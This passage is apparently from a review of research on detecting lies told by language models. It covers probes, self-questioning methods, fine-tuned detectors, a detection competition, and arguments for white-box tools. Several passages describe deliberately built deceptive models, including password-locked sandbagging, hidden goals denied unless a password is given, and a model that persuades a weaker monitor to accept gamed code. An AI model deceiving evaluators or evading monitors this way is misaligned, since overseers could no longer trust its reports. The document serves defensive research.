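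A linear probe has one advantage over a trained reporter because it can't work out for itself what an engineer would conclude. It can report that conclusion instead of the truth only if the model already represents it. In the "quirky" models, probes trained on easy questions mostly tracked the truth, but nothing required those models to represent what human reviewers would overlook.

Recasting the truth probe as a deception probe replaced one ambiguity in the training examples with another. Labelling examples by an instruction to be honest or deceptive avoids the problem of mistaken engineers, because experimenters know which instruction they gave. But these examples don't distinguish lying from being told to lie.

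### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what someone wants to claim with the probe. Cooney and colleagues argue for the weak hope, in which a detector is only one auditing tool among several. Their first reason is that developers ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. Their second is that a model could be unaware of its own harmful goal, in which case even perfect honesty wouldn't reveal it.

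Cooney and colleagues argue for the strong hope, which is to make confident claims about a model's beliefs. They say the most dangerous models would need to be aware of their goal in many contexts, since otherwise they couldn't carry out a coherent plan over many conversations. Evidence of such a belief would also help to interpret a single harmful act, which by itself might be a mistake unlikely to recur.

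A calculation shows what the strong hope requires. Suppose auditors initially give a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal and will lie about it. They ask, and the detector stays silent. If the detector has a recall of r and a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that the model has the goal is now

0.2(1 − r) / [0.2(1 − r) + 0.8 × 0.99].

The Did-You-Lie probe's median result on trained lies would imply a recall of roughly 31% at that false-positive rate. With that recall, the chance falls only to 15%. Lowering it to 5% requires a recall of 79%, or 95% if the auditors start from a 50% chance.

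Some detectors reach these figures on prompted lies. It is harder to show that the recall measured on test models also holds for the model under audit. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might recognise the test and tell lies there that are easier to detect than those it tells in deployment. They also note that a team building test models has far less computing power than a company training a leading model, so its test models may be easier to catch lying.

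They describe the strong hope as the implicit target of most earlier lie-detection work and cite three examples: *How to Catch an AI Liar*, the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and Anthropic's 2025 study. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 mostly supports weaker claims. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes predicted misbehaviour without a theory of belief. Bürger and colleagues described their classifier as detecting lies, which implies knowledge of what the model believes, but they tested it on about a hundred clear role-played replies. The threshold of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe is unstable, which is a smaller problem for a monitor with human review than for a claim about beliefs. The probe scores for Cedar, the sandbagging model, were useful as one signal for further investigation.

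Wang and colleagues, whose best detectors were not probes, also discuss uses that mostly fall under the weak hope. They conclude, with substantial uncertainty, that many of their detectors may be borderline useful for searching stored conversations for lies.

### Asking the suspect

In the ELK problem, probes had no obvious rival, because an overseer who can't check an answer can't judge it by reading it. Wang and colleagues kept this restriction by barring methods from using labels or other supervision that required understanding the test settings, though methods could train on unrelated data.

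The researchers compared methods in five settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied in two of them, under MASK's pressure prompts and when a user implied a harmful purpose. The other three used models that the researchers had trained to hide something: a mathematical ability locked by a password, an instruction written in a simple cipher, or a goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores answers during training. The cipher setting resembles a small version of ELK. The model obeys the encoded instruction but denies knowing about it, and an overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell that it is lying.

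The simplest method quoted the conversation to the same model in a fresh context and asked whether it contained false statements. This reached an average AUROC of 0.82. Training the model further on honest replies to unrelated prompts, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty, raised the average to 0.88. Training a model to lie had therefore not taught it to keep lying when the question was asked in another form. Wang and colleagues note that they had put little effort into building models that would keep lying.

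Probes did worse in early experiments by Wang and colleagues. An instruction-pair probe on Claude Haiku 3.5 had an AUROC of 0.696 on the role-playing test set, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported 0.964 with Llama 3.3 70B. Using only the last token raised the best result to 0.816. After further poor results on MASK and on the model with the hidden goal, they dropped probes.

The other methods received much more development, so the comparison is uneven, and Wang and colleagues advise caution about their negative results. They also found one white-box method that beat all the others in a single setting. It used a feature in Haiku's activations that marks correct multiple-choice answers, and it identified every lie told to users who had harmful purposes. It worked because the feature matched the question format, and it would have been useless for lies about hidden goals.

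Some of their methods returned to ELK's original aim of getting the answer itself instead of a warning. Honesty training raised the average share of honest replies from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. The model with the hidden goal sometimes listed its trained habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Auditors could then test the confession directly. If so, they may not need the extra training, because asking four times with an honesty prompt and keeping any confession worked about as well in that setting.

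Most of the detectors flagged around 5% of Claude's replies to ordinary requests. Some of the flagged replies did contain inaccuracies, so the false-positive rate is uncertain. At that rate of flagging, the detectors could help people search an archive, but they flag too many replies to be used for interrupting conversations.

### Training on lies that models really told

Instruction-pair probes learn from text that experimenters inserted, which might explain why they transfer poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this explanation as part of research for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, built mainly around falsehoods that open models wrote themselves. The settings included factual lies, agreement with a user's mistake, deliberate underperformance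 and false accounts of the model's own reasoning.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether the assistant had lied, so their detectors were whole language models rather than probes. Training on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Combining more of the available datasets didn't help. A detector trained on denials of the ability to read ASCII art transferred to bad chess moves, but one trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the type of lie did.

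Text written by the model itself is therefore not enough to produce a general detector. The result doesn't show whether the same is true for probes, which use a model's existing representations instead of changing its weights. The labels were also uncertain. About a quarter changed when Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the examples, and the researchers found even the revised labels hard to trust.

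One of their explanations would affect every kind of detector. In some examples, a star marks a wrong option, and the model picks it and gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. The model may have no access to the real cause of its choice. If so, it has no latent knowledge of the cause for a detector to find, and the reason it gives is false but not a lie.

The strongest results again came from prompting models to say whether an AI had lied. Qwen3-235B detected lies this way with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, without fine-tuning. Models generally did better when asked about another AI's conduct than about their own.

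### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 competition run by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, compared the two approaches directly and drew submissions from 19 teams. The suspect models came from three families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, a detector could question the suspect and use a trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities.

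EleutherAI entered both tracks. Its black-box detector worked in four steps:

1. **Answer the question.** The judge sees the conversation with the suspect's final reply hidden and gives its own answer.
2. **List the claims.** The judge rewrites the suspect's reply as a numbered list of factual statements.
3. **Give a verdict.** The judge decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive.
4. **Swap the options.** The judge decides again with the two options in reverse order, to cancel any preference for the one listed first.

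The table gives average AUROCs over the three model families, on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The difference between 0.945 and 0.926 is weak evidence about probes. The white-box entry used the same text judge and gave equal weight to the suspect's probabilities of "yes" and "no" when asked whether its reply was accurate and honest. It used a linear probe only when the transcript contained tool use and the judge found no factual claim to check. Most of the gain probably came from the suspect's answers. The gain was largest, at 0.06, for the Qwen model on Notus, and EleutherAI observed that judging its own conversations worked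 well for Qwen but not for the other families.

These scores come from the validation leaderboards, and the organisers reserved hidden test data for the final ranking. On the last day another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on both boards. It scored roughly 0.97 on the white-box board and 0.95 on the black-box board, also a gap of only about 0.02.

The contest is very different from ELK because the judge first supplies its own answer and treats it as correct, while ELK deals with cases where the overseer has no answer. EleutherAI investigated this shortcut with 120 trivia conversations in which Gemma 3 27B always gave the same reply, that it didn't know. In separate tests, Gemma had answered half of the questions correctly all five times and the other half wrongly every time. The reply was therefore a lie in half of the conversations, but the wording gave no clue as to which half.

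Three judges still separated the two halves, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Sorting the questions by whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer them correctly separated the halves better, with an AUROC of 0.82. When questions were grouped by whether the judge knew the answer, separation within each group was indistinguishable from chance. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's, which works because models learn from much the same text. It should fail for the facts ELK is about, which only the model being tested knows.

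After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each performed very well on some, but each also ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one. Probes that reverse like this are hard to use without knowing the type of lie in advance, so EleutherAI suggests training many narrow probes and using a language model to determine when each is relevant. Despite its results, EleutherAI doesn't believe anyone can solve lie detection robustly without looking inside the model.

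### The case for white-box tools

The deception team at FAR.AI argues for this position in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). They describe a threat in three stages: a model becomes deceptively misaligned, it passes its evaluations by deceiving the evaluators, and it causes harm after release, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. A lie detector would be most useful at the second stage, because developers could find the fault and try again before release.

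The team built three models to illustrate the weaknesses of text monitors. The first judges dangerous replies accurately, except that it approves its own replies when they help with biological weapons, and it recognises its own writing without a label. The second writes code that passes only the given test case and adds an argument that persuades a weaker monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, to accept the code even after being warned about this trick. The third always uses the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions and denies having this goal unless the prompt contains a password.

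These examples show how text monitors can fail, but not that a probe would succeed in the same cases. In the third example, the denial itself reveals nothing, but an auditor could still notice the repeated word by comparing many physics answers.

The argument for probes is about strategic deception. A model can learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex, but to deceive only when it won't be caught, or to invent fitting excuses, it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. A linear probe can detect that representation without being as capable as the model, and it has no goals that would lead it to collude with the model. The argument is plausible for scheming models, but it gives no reassurance about the sincere code reviewer, which isn't hiding anything.

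FAR.AI's team acknowledges that probes may find it harder to generalise, since a text monitor starts with broad knowledge of the world and a probe starts with none. The team's later FIBS probes partly answer this concern, since they caught more agent misconduct than text monitors did. They also told apart identical denials from two models, which is the best evidence so far that probes have an advantage. A model trained against either kind of detector may learn to evade it.

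How much companies rely on such probes is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that probing had already played a useful role in alignment audits of leading models, but auditing a model is different from monitoring live conversations for deception. In March 2026, FAR.AI's team asked companies to disclose how well their monitoring works at scale and whether speed, accuracy or the false-positive rate matters most to them. The team wrote that outside researchers were designing their evaluations without full knowledge of what the companies had already learned.
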